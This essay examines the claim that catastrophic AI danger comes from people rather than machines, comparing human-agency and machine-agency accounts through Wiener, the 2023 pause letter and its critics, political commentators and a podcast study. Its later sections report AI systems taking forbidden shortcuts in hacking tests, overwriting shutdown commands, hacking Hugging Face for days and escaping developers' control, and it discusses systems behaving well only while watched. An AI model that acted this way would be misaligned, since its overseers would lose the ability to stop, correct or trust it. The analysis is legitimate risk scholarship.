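# "The danger is people, not machines": a rival account of catastrophic AI risk

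## The claim and the account it opposes

The claim is that catastrophic danger from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the people and institutions that build, own and use AI systems, rather than from machines with aims of their own. It became common as a reply to warnings of human extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their "giant AI experiments" (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025). Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) replied that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risks come "not from the tech, but from the people who control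 it".

People hold this view for different reasons. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, a 2021 critique of large language models, argued something similar in a 2023 statement. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build a machine too capable for humans to control, and that companies can do damage by trying. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of a book by Garrison Lovely, quotes Lovely's complaint that "a tiny group of people" with enormous resources is trying to make the rest of us obsolete. Lovely's version is hard to classify because he blames people for building machines that would take everyone's place, and the 2023 open letter had already included the question of whether anyone should develop minds that might "obsolete and replace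 us".

The *human-agency account* is the view that catastrophic AI risk comes from the people and institutions that build, own and use AI. It opposes the *machine-agency account*, the view that this risk comes largely from capable AI systems pursuing aims nobody intended.

### One crash, told two ways

In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was developing hit and killed a person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, begin with the explanation commentators first gave, that the car's brittle vision system had failed. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly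 thinking of cutting the whole unit. In this second account, the company's decisions caused the death, and the vision system hardly matters.

The second telling is better because it explains more and identifies something people could have done differently. The crash is also an easy case for the human-agency account, since the car failed to brake because people had disabled the brake, and no machine was pursuing anything. Suppose instead that engineers leave every safeguard on and the system finds a way round them because doing so scores better on its task. A company still built the system and chose to run it, so one can still describe what happened as something a company did, but that description no longer explains why the system acted as it did. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a harder case of this sort.

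It matters, too, which company did which part. The *developer* trains an AI system and the *operator* puts it to work. Uber was both.

### What the terms mean

*Misalignment* means that an AI system acts on aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. The system need not be conscious or malicious; "aim" here means whatever its behaviour reliably steers towards. Brookings gives a common example from a computer race. The developers rewarded a program for collecting points because they assumed that points went with winning, but the program learned to go round in circles collecting points without winning.

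*Misuse* means that a person or institution uses an AI system to cause harm, and the system does as it is told. Examples include automated phishing and faked video for political disruption. *Power concentration* means that a few people, firms or states gain control over others and can no longer be checked. It may grow out of misuse, as when a government uses AI to surveil its own population, but also out of ordinary commercial success. *Structural risk* is danger that arises from incentives and competition among many actors, without any single bad actor or faulty system.

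*Catastrophic* harm is harm on the scale of a society or the world. *Existential* harm means extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish the two by whether humanity recovers. They define a catastrophe as affecting something like a tenth of the world's population or more, with humanity eventually recovering, as Europe did after the Black Death. Humanity never recovers from an existential disaster. They count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as existential, and such a regime could exist without a disobedient machine. Someone can therefore hold the human-agency account and still believe that humanity's whole future is at stake.

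### The argument for danger from machines, step by step

The machine-agency account does not depend on a machine that turns evil. The argument for it runs as follows.

1. *Training selects behaviour; it does not install chosen aims.* Developers do not write a modern AI system's aims into it as lines of code. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, score what the network produces, and change the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, many times over. They end up with a system that does well on the score. Nobody picked whatever it is inside the system that produces the good behaviour.

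2. *The resulting aims may differ from the intended ones.* Many different aims can produce the same high score in training. On a course where the quickest way to collect points led across the finishing line, a program that aimed at points and a program that aimed at winning would have behaved alike. The two come apart when circumstances change, or when the system hits on a route that the developers had not thought of. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use the name "proxy gaming" for the case where a system pushes a flawed objective to an extreme. They add that aims might also drift later, as a system adapts to a changing environment.

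3. *For almost any aim, a capable system would do better with more resources and less interference.* Money, computing power and influence are useful for curing diseases and equally useful for making paper clips. So is staying switched on, because a system that someone has switched off finishes nothing. Brookings cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on the point: a generally intelligent system with a goal would work out subgoals for itself, control of its environment among them, and the subgoal of survival would be the most dangerous. No developer has to program in a survival instinct for this to happen.

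4. *People may deploy such a system before they can tell.* If a system can work out that testers are watching, it has a reason to behave well for as long as they watch, and good test results then prove little. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AIs "appearing to be under control when they are not". Competition makes matters worse, since it rewards whoever releases first.

The four-step account assumes that the system is capable enough that people cannot simply stop it. Well-known versions expect it to become that capable through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which criticizes the account, describes it as a chain from intelligence explosion to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to lethal misalignment, and traces it to I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014.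 Refuting the intelligence explosion would weaken the account, because a slow and limited rise in capability leaves people more time to notice trouble. But steps 1 and 2 would still stand, since the racing program went wrong in just that way even though it could do hardly anything.

Some critics attack step 3. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He says humans like to dominate rivals because natural selection made them that way, and an engineered system need not share the trait. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone produces ambition. It is a weaker objection to step 3 as stated, which treats resources only as a means, useful even to a system with a mundane aim.

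Other critics say only that AI is a tool. That may settle who should answer for it, but not whether it will do what its owner meant. Brookings, for example, insists that AI models do only what humans tell them to do, then grants a few lines later that a badly specified task, given to a sufficiently capable tool, could end in disaster. Brookings also judged such systems to be remote, but on evidence from mid-2025 that has not held up well.

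Step 4 is about people. Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is "Don't build one". Defenders of the machine-agency account would mostly agree, but they fear that the builders won't know they have built one.

### Wiener's two warnings

Both accounts go back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician behind cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. One chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) discusses an idea from Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed an earlier book of Wiener's in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather data on production, markets and average human psychology, work out the most probable course of events, and so make the state the best-informed player in every human game.

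In the 1954 text, Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take over. He feared instead that machines "helpless by themselves" would let one person or bloc tighten their control over the rest of humanity. The danger, he wrote, is "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it", a line that the editorial headnote to Pinker's essay repeats with approval. Pinker describes the 1950 edition as darker and quotes its warning of a "threatening new Fascism" dependent on the governing machine.

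That is more or less the whole human-agency account, some seventy years early. But Wiener thought people were safe from domination by the machine only "so far", because it could not yet take in the vast range of possibilities in human affairs. In the same chapter, Wiener also worried about the machine itself, writing that a machine that can learn is like the genie in the bottle and "will in no way be obliged" to decide as we would have decided. Wiener still held people responsible, and warned that anyone who throws responsibility onto the machine, whether it learns or not, will find the responsibility coming back. Wiener also counted armies and corporations that use human beings as cogs and levers as machines of flesh and blood, just as deadly as those of metal.

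By 1960 the second worry had become the main one. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Draughts programs that learned from past games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and to that extent their makers no longer fully controlled them. Wiener then described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before anyone learns that production should have stopped. He also described a machine that learns push-button warfare from war games. If the rules of the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

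Speed made this worse. Wiener warned that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. He concluded that they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The 1960 article contains the second of the four steps above, much of the fourth, and little of the third. The bottle factory does not resist anybody; its owner finds out late. Wiener came closest to the third step in a remark about slavery, that owners want slaves to be intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. People are involved in all of these examples too, since an owner programs the factory and staff officers write the rules of a war game. Wiener seems to have seen no need to choose between the two warnings.

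In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote, in a passage that Brookings quotes, that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. This division may be too neat, because who controls AI still matters as AI improves. A government with a very capable and perfectly obedient system would be a long-term problem.

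### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts commonly sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accident, where systems behave in unintended ways. They classed misalignment as accident, which is slightly odd because a misaligned system may be acting very competently.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident cover only the last link in a chain of causes. They added a third perspective, which they called structural, and distinguished the three by asking what change would have prevented the harm. Changing a malicious person's motives or access would have prevented misuse, and a more careful or more competent engineer would have prevented an accident. A structural risk would remain about as high even if any one person behaved better. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep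 than what set it off.

Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a world war. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. Their AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI helps one state find another's hidden missiles, both have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the war that follows need not involve any AI. The Uber crash also has a structural side, because anyone who replaced the engineer who switched off the brake would face the same competitors and the same chief executive.

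The slogan "the danger is people" may mean that bad people will do harm with AI, or that decent people under pressure will do reckless things with it. The two readings need different evidence, and removing the bad people helps only with the first.

Negligence doesn't fit neatly into the division between accident and misuse. A company that knows a release is risky and goes ahead intends no harm, but calling the result an accident seems too lenient. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the author to mean that negligent but unintended events may account for most of the existential risk. Rohin Shah answers in the same discussion that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and people blame Boeing for them.

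The Center for AI Safety's overview, by Hendrycks and colleagues, came out in 2023, the year of the extinction warnings. It lists four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AIs. Only the last is about machines out of control. The overview classes censorship and mass surveillance that concentrate power irreversibly as malicious use, but others classify the same risks differently.

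| Risk | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Misalignment | Accident | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |
| Competitive pressure | Structure | AI race | Amplifier of other risks |
| Power concentration | Structure (monopolistic markets) | Malicious use | Systemic risk |

People who warn of rogue AI have therefore also considered the part humans play, though a list of four headings can't show whether they give it enough attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and the public from surveillance, manipulation and military misuse of AI. This complaint is about attention, so it is compatible with everything in the overview.

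### What a reader has to settle

Judging the claim takes several separate questions, and an answer to one rarely carries over to the next.

- What exactly is the speaker denying? That people must answer for what AI does is one statement, and that AI systems cannot act on unintended aims is another. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.
- Do AI systems in fact act on aims that nobody gave them, and does this get better or worse as they become more capable?
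- Could people with perfectly obedient AI bring about a catastrophe, and by what route?
- Is there an honest way to compare the two dangers in size, given that neither catastrophe has happened?
- When a system does something that nobody asked for, does the developer answer for it, or the operator, or both?
- Can both accounts be true of the same event?
- Do the remedies for one danger help with the other? Keeping the most capable systems in a few closely guarded hands might make a rogue system less likely, and it would also hand those few a great deal of power.

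## How to tell which version of the claim is being made

In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Hiltzik (2026) tells readers to worry instead about the humans behind the bots. His claim depends largely on what he means by "on their own". He could mean that AI systems have no aims that might endanger anyone. He could mean that they might have such aims, but that human aims are the bigger worry. He could mean only that somebody starts every AI system and should be held responsible for the damage, or only that if a system ever does get out of control, greedy and hurried people will have caused it. A reader can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others.

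### Four versions and a question for each

The human-agency account comes in four versions, which differ mainly in what they grant about misalignment.

| Version | What the speaker asserts | What the speaker grants about misalignment | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Misalignment is not a real danger | Nothing, or only harmless glitches | AI systems that pursue unintended aims and can do serious harm in the process |
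| Ranking | Misalignment is a smaller danger than misuse or power concentration | It is real and could go badly | Evidence that misalignment is at least as large a danger, by the speaker's own measure |
| Responsibility | People must answer for what AI systems do | Nothing either way | A harm that nobody who built or ran the system could have foreseen or prevented |
| Root cause | People's incentives produce misalignment | It is real, and better incentives would remove most of it | Developers with no rivals and plenty of time who still cannot give a system the aims they intend |

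A quick way to identify the version that denies misalignment is to ask whether any danger would remain if every operator were well meaning and careful. Someone who holds that version has to answer no, or nearly no, because they think all the harm starts with a person who wants it or who isn't paying attention. Anyone who answers "yes, some" has granted that the machine's own behaviour matters.

A speaker who denies that the machines themselves are the danger may mean that AI systems can never have aims, that today's systems are too weak for their aims to matter, or that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be kind. One clear case of a system steering towards something nobody asked for would refute the first claim. Refuting the second would take a system that could also do real damage. The racing program that went round in circles for points doesn't refute it, because the program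 was misaligned but nobody got hurt. People who make the second claim also have to keep checking it, because AI systems keep getting more capable.

Ranking misuse above misalignment requires a measure of danger. Misuse could be much more likely than misalignment and still be the smaller danger, if misalignment would be far worse when it happened. Which danger is greater could also change over time. One useful test is to ask how the speaker would divide a fixed budget for reducing AI risk. A speaker who would give misalignment a tenth of the money is ranking the two dangers, while one who would give it nothing is probably denying, in politer words, that misalignment is a danger.

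The responsibility version is about people's obligations, not how AI systems behave, so a laboratory demonstration of misalignment is not evidence against it. To identify this version, one can ask, "If a system did something that nobody asked for, would you dispute that it did so, or only that this excuses its owners?" Someone who only wants to hold the owners responsible can accept the machine-agency account as a description of events.

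The root-cause version differs from denial because it depends on misalignment being real, though supporters of both talk about greed and haste. One way to test the root-cause version is to ask whether developers would know how to build a system that keeps to its intended aims if competition stopped tomorrow and they had all the time they wanted. If they would, incentives are the root of the trouble. If they wouldn't, incentives explain why companies take the risk, but not why it exists.

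The responsibility version of the claim is compatible with any of the other three. The denial and root-cause versions are incompatible with each other, at least when they are about the same machine, although people often assert them together.

### The pause letter and the reply to it

Most readers took the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) as a warning about machines, with good reason. It describes "powerful digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". On that description, plenty of danger would remain even if every operator had good intentions.

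But the same short letter also contains much of the human-agency account. It describes AI laboratories as caught in a race to build and deploy ever stronger systems. That is a structural risk, and close to the root-cause version of the claim. The letter says that decisions about whether to develop minds that might replace us must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". It calls for independent audits of safety measures, new regulators and "liability for AI-caused harm". So people who feared runaway machines also wanted someone held responsible for the harm those machines caused, and saw no contradiction between the two.

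The letter's opening sentence, about AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", cites the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in a footnote. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, disliked being associated with the letter. On 31 March 2023 they published a reply through DAIR, a research institute that works on AI ethics.

The reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, opens with a summary saying that AI is already doing harm and that the harm comes from "the acts of people and corporations" that use automated systems. A later passage holds the builders of these systems accountable, rather than the systems themselves. The summary focuses on operators and the later passage on developers, but both place responsibility on people or companies.

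They also go further in the passages that Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reproduces, calling the powerful digital minds "imagined" and "imaginary" and saying that public concern should focus instead on the exploitative practices of the companies claiming to build them. This is denial, which the responsibility claim doesn't require, because a company can be fully accountable for a system that does have unintended aims.

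"Imaginary" could mean that no such systems existed in March 2023, or that none ever will. The reason they give is that inflated, humanlike language deceives people into thinking that "there is a sentient being behind the synthetic media". This is a sound warning to chatbot users, but it fails as an argument against misalignment, because a text generator that isn't sentient could still be misaligned. If "imaginary" was a judgement about what AI systems could do, it has aged badly, because Hiltzik's column was a response to several episodes in 2026 in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and went on hacking sprees.

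PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes more of the statement, including the present harms the four authors want people to look at: the exploitation of workers and mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people". They describe the race towards larger AI experiments as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". This sounds like the root-cause version, and someone who feared misalignment could adopt the sentence. But the four authors mean that the profit motive produces exploitation and inequality. They can hardly say that it also produces misaligned minds, because they have called those minds imaginary.

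Once the versions are separated, the two sides disagree about less than their tone suggests. The letter opposed letting unelected tech leaders decide the future, and the reply refused to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals". Both called for ways to mark synthetic media. When Fox Business asked whether the institute was unconcerned about present harms, it pointed to a page of answers on its website that begins "Absolutely not" and lists discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, among other harms. The two sides disagreed about whether very capable AI systems are a danger in themselves, and the responsibility argument has no bearing on that question.

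Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter who objected to how it used her work, made a different argument. She had argued in a co-authored paper that AI already in wide use could affect how the world handles climate change and nuclear war. AI, she told Reuters, "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". She was describing an existential risk that doesn't require a rogue machine, but she did not say that rogue machines are imaginary. It is a mistake to read her criticism of the letter as a denial of the risk.

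### Two essays that rank

On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others in signing the one-sentence statement on extinction (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Lazar and two colleagues replied the same day on the website of fast.ai, the organisation of one of them, Jeremy Howard. Their essay ranks the risk of extinction against other risks, although its subtitle, about risks coming from the people who control technology, could be read as denying that risk. They grant in the second paragraph that recent progress may have raised the chance of some future system going rogue and wiping out humanity, but they deny that reducing this chance is a global priority.

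Their central argument is that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do at a much earlier stage. They don't explain why, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. If an act of destruction takes a certain level of technical ability and the will to carry it out, a malicious person already has the will and needs AI only for the ability. A rogue AI would need both, and would also have to act without human help or against human resistance, so the person would be able to do it first.

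The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, and it covers more than people who intend harm, since Lazar and colleagues explicitly include those who use AI negligently or recklessly. But it assumes that destruction needs someone who wants it, while the machine-agency account is about systems that do harm in the course of pursuing something else. Nor does the fact that one risk comes earlier show that it is bigger.

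Another of the essay's arguments is about urgency. Lazar and colleagues supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. They added that if the signatories thought otherwise, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. The guess was fair in 2023, but in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Anyone repeating the urgency argument today needs new support for it. The argument about rogue humans does not depend on the date in the same way, and the challenge about the data centres has become more pointed. Lazar and colleagues also worried that rules aimed at future rogue AI would entrench the companies best placed to misuse their power. That worry is about remedies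 and would stand even if the ranking turned out wrong.

Hubinger's estimate was part of the news that prompted the technology journalist Carl Franzen to write the column *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He sees a "much higher risk" in people sending AI on destructive missions than in AI exterminating us of its own accord. He still favours international work on AI security, so he would give misalignment some resources. The column therefore appears to rank the two risks.

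Franzen ranks misalignment low mainly because any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. This is the "clever, therefore kind" form of denial. Pinker, who is also skeptical of extinction warnings, has already supplied the objection that being smart is not the same as wanting something. On that view, intelligence doesn't bring a wish to protect people any more than a wish to dominate them, so the two optimists' premises cannot both be true. Franzen's argument also covers only deliberate extermination, but a system seeking resources for some mundane aim could threaten people without being hostile to them.

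His fallback is that people would have many tools to fight back with, including other powerful AIs on humanity's side. This is a better argument for a ranking. He accepts that some systems might turn out hostile and bets that enough of the others won't. Whether that's a good bet depends on how reliably developers can produce friendly ones, so it can't be a reason to stop worrying about alignment.

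### The same slogan on the left and the right

Marc Andreessen's politics have little in common with those of Gebru and her co-authors. He is a venture capitalist, and his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his firm a16z in June 2023, calls developing AI a moral obligation. The essay is also a pure example of denial. It argues that AI "doesn't have goals" because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

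Andreessen considers five common fears about AI: that it will kill us, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, worsen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four. He accepts the fifth, although he thinks it is close to a tautology, since people can use any tool for good or ill. He would address it with existing criminal law and AI systems built for defence. He then adds another risk, which he calls the "single greatest risk of AI", that China will achieve global dominance in the technology before the West does. He accuses China's government of wanting to use AI to control populations.

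Andreessen agrees with the Stochastic Parrots statement that the danger is people and that the digital minds are imaginary, but he draws the opposite conclusion about nearly everything else. The statement warns that companies are rapidly centralising power. Andreessen thinks this fear repeats Marx's mistake, because the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everybody. The statement also objects to the AI race, which he wants the West to win.

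In the autumn of 2026 the claim turned up all over the political map.

- Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, writes as an opponent of American wars. The biggest threat, she says, is "the same oligarchs and empire managers as usual", not superintelligence.
- Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, a column for the conservative site HotAir, considers Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, "hardly the most important thing to worry about". Strom's first worry is totalitarian control of information, with AI companies and the Democratic Party in charge of it.
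- Glenn Reynolds's column for the *New York Post*, listed in RealClearPolitics' *Regulation, 'Guidance' and AI's Real Threat to Humanity* (2026), goes out under the line that there is no ghost in the machine and that the people behind it are the ones to worry about.
- Franzen, a self-described progressive and consistent Democratic voter, agrees with President Trump about not overreacting to fears of extinction, and then names Trump's own administration as the clearest evidence of the real danger.

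Judging by these lines, Johnstone and Strom are ranking the dangers. Reynolds's line leans towards denial, though misalignment doesn't require a ghost. Garzón (2026), writing from the ecosocialist left in *Have we lost control over AI?*, says that Frankenstein's monster distracts us from the doctor. The image doesn't suit either ranking or denial very well. In Mary Shelley's novel the doctor is certainly to blame, but the monster does kill people, and the doctor didn't tell it to. The comparison is a good argument for holding makers responsible, but a poor one for doubting that what they make is dangerous.

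This spread of opinion is little evidence for or against the claim, but it does mean that nobody can infer which version a speaker holds from their politics, or their politics from the slogan. "People" may refer to criminals, chief executives, the Chinese Communist Party or the White House, so it helps to ask which the speaker means.

The claim that talk of extinction serves the AI industry is separate from all of these versions, since a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. Lennard (2026) makes this claim in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, setting aside what the executives really believe. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, and Strom make the same claim in their own ways.

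### How often people make the claim, and what they disagree about

Essays picked by hand show that the versions exist, but not how common they are. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried a more systematic approach, using the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, except for two that were unavailable. The podcast is a series of long interviews with many guests from technology and science, and these episodes were released between April 2018 and March 2026. The researchers extracted each guest's conclusions about the risks and effects of AI and the premises behind them, including unspoken ones.

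Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, did the extraction separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their results and made the final decision. The models also sorted the premises into five types: present or past facts, forecasts, causes and effects, definitions, and values.

Of 1,943 conclusions about AI, 209 concerned existential risk. The models labelled 87 of these optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs in which both came from the same speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. A pair counted as a real disagreement only if nobody could hold both conclusions at once. The models judged that 82% of the pairs met this test.

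The next step was to find the root disagreements, which are those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else they disagreed about. On average, 40.1% of the roots were causal claims and 25.7% were forecasts, so about two-thirds were about how things work or what will happen. Facts made up 19.0% and values 11.1%. If guests had disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it, facts would have made up 38.6% of the roots.

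The denial, ranking and root cause versions of the human-agency account depend on claims about causes and forecasts, while the responsibility version is mostly about values. Judging by these interviews, people who argue about extinction seldom disagree about who deserves the blame, even when they talk about blame the loudest.

The researchers also grouped the arguments by causal story. Eight speakers each made one argument in the group "Risk is human misuse, not autonomous AI agency", which has three steps. First, AI systems are tools that people direct, without a will of their own. Second, the harm comes from human decisions that AI enables or amplifies, such as surveillance, manipulation and weapons. Third, the danger to civilisation therefore comes from misuse rather than from autonomous AI. The first step denies that AI has a will of its own, and the conclusion depends on that denial.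 Someone who ranks misuse as the greater danger could accept the second step and reject the first, but could then conclude only that *more* of the danger comes from misuse.

Those eight speakers are fewer than the twelve who argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans in them. But other speakers also saw people as the danger. Seven described powerful AI ending up in a few hands and making authoritarian control possible, perhaps permanently, and three more feared malevolent people seeking to cause as much harm as they could. The study classes these arguments as pessimistic. It therefore counts the same worry about people with AI as optimism when a guest uses it to dismiss rogue AI, and as pessimism when a guest presents it as a route to catastrophe. Koçak and her colleagues describe the disagreement as one over "whether misuse displaces or compounds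 autonomous-system risk", which neatly summarizes the difference between denial and the other versions of the claim.

The robotics researcher Sergey Levine, one of the guests, said that current AI risks have more to do with human misuse and with systems that aren't yet safe and reliable enough than with systems being too capable or inherently dangerous. The models labelled this optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about safety. Levine's claim ranks risks, and the word "current" limits it to the systems that existed when he made it.

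Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and accepted 196 without reservation. But they checked them against interview summaries that language models had also written, so they would have missed any errors in the summaries. Extraction can also change which version of the claim an argument seems to belong to. One of the students had recorded AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that AI and the internet would concentrate wealth and power as a separate conclusion. The models had made it a premise for another conclusion, that debates about aligning very advanced AI are a distraction. The student thought this reasonable, and perhaps it was, but it turned a fear about power into support for an argument against worrying about machines.

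The bigger limit is that all of this comes from one podcast. One host chose the guests, who tend to enjoy talking about technology at length. The share of speakers who blame misuse and the small share of disputes about values could both be different among, say, scholars of AI ethics or trade unionists. The researchers do not judge whether any of the arguments is sound.

### Evidence for the wrong version

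The most common mistake in this debate is to defend one version of the claim with evidence for another. Andreessen does this when he writes that AI is "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". Nobody disputes that people build, own and use AI, and those are excellent reasons for holding people responsible. The dispute is about whether people control it, and owning something is not evidence of controlling it. In Wiener's example, the owner of an automated bottle factory may be bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production, even though he owns every machine.

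Johnstone's chief example is a case CNN reported in September 2026. An AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and according to CNN, the American military was already moving to intercept the ship when people noticed the error. This is good evidence that armed forces can do something terrible with AI, and that somebody should answer for introducing it. But nobody in the story wanted false intelligence. The system produced it anyway, and officials believed it, so the example hardly shows that machines are the lesser worry. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, similarly treats somebody forgetting to switch a system off as a reason to think rogue AI isn't real.

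People who fear misaligned AI make the reverse mistake when they treat a system that defied its instructions as an answer to everyone who says the danger is people. Such a case counts heavily against Andreessen. If it was serious enough, it might persuade Lazar and colleagues to reorder their priorities. But it gives Gebru and her co-authors no reason to change their minds about accountability. If the company that built the system had been rushing to beat a rival, a supporter of the root-cause version would cite the case as evidence for their view.

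## How to test the claim that AI systems have no aims of their own

Evidence about how AI systems behave can refute the denial version of the human-agency account, which says that misalignment is not a real danger. People usually defend this version by saying that AI is a tool with no will, that somebody can always switch it off, that it does what people tell it to, that fear of it is really fear of companies, and that people have plenty of ways to control it. Several of these are good reasons to believe something weaker than denial.

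### A tool without a will

The argument that AI is only a tool is stronger than Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster suggests. A language model does nothing until somebody gives it an input, and it will play almost any part the input calls for. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare such a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. They also warn that people readily see beliefs and desires in anything that behaves a little like a person. Early in the twentieth century, crowds believed a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, when his trainer was unknowingly cueing him by breathing out at the right moment.

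Arvind Narayanan, one of Lazar's co-authors on the reply to the extinction statement, has since built an outlook on the idea that AI is a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as something that people "can and should remain in control of". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial.

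A system can be misaligned without having a will, as long as it steers toward a result. An observer can test for steering from the outside by blocking the route the system is taking and seeing whether it finds another route to the same result. A toaster fails this test, but a thermostat, which nobody thinks wants anything, passes it in a small way because it runs the heating longer if someone opens a window.

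Current AI systems do much better than thermostats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that models in its hacking tests often tried several forbidden shortcuts to the same answer, sometimes in a single run. Summerfield and colleagues, who dislike loose talk about what models want, accept that AI agents already form goals that nobody gave them. For example, an agent working on a coding problem may decide by itself to download a software library. That is harmless and usually welcome, but the third step of the machine-agency argument, in which a system seeks resources because they help with whatever it is doing, relies on the same ability. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that even if AI has no wants, it already acts as though it did.

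### The off switch

Gyges writes that "you can just unplug the AI we have now". People have to supply its electricity, hardware and maintenance almost round the clock. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own power, spare parts and air-conditioned warehouse with armed guards, but thinks we are nowhere close to that.

It seems right that a present-day system could not outlast people who were determined to stop it. That doesn't show that the system has no unintended aims, only that people can put an end to them if they notice in time. OpenAI could have shut down its agents when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack went on for days.

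Gyges proposes making companies monitor what they are doing, as airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants must. That is sensible advice, but the comparison undermines the argument, since operators monitor a reactor because accidents are a real danger.

Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. Summerfield and colleagues are unimpressed by experiments of this kind, because the model may have conflicting orders, to get as many answers right as possible and to stop. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. The model might waver between the two, and nobody would see that as a danger to humanity.

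They are right that wavering between two orders doesn't reveal a desire to survive. But people often give conflicting orders, and a shutdown command is unreliable if a system sometimes continues its task instead, whatever the reason. Gyges could fairly reply that unplugging the machine would still have stopped the system in this experiment.

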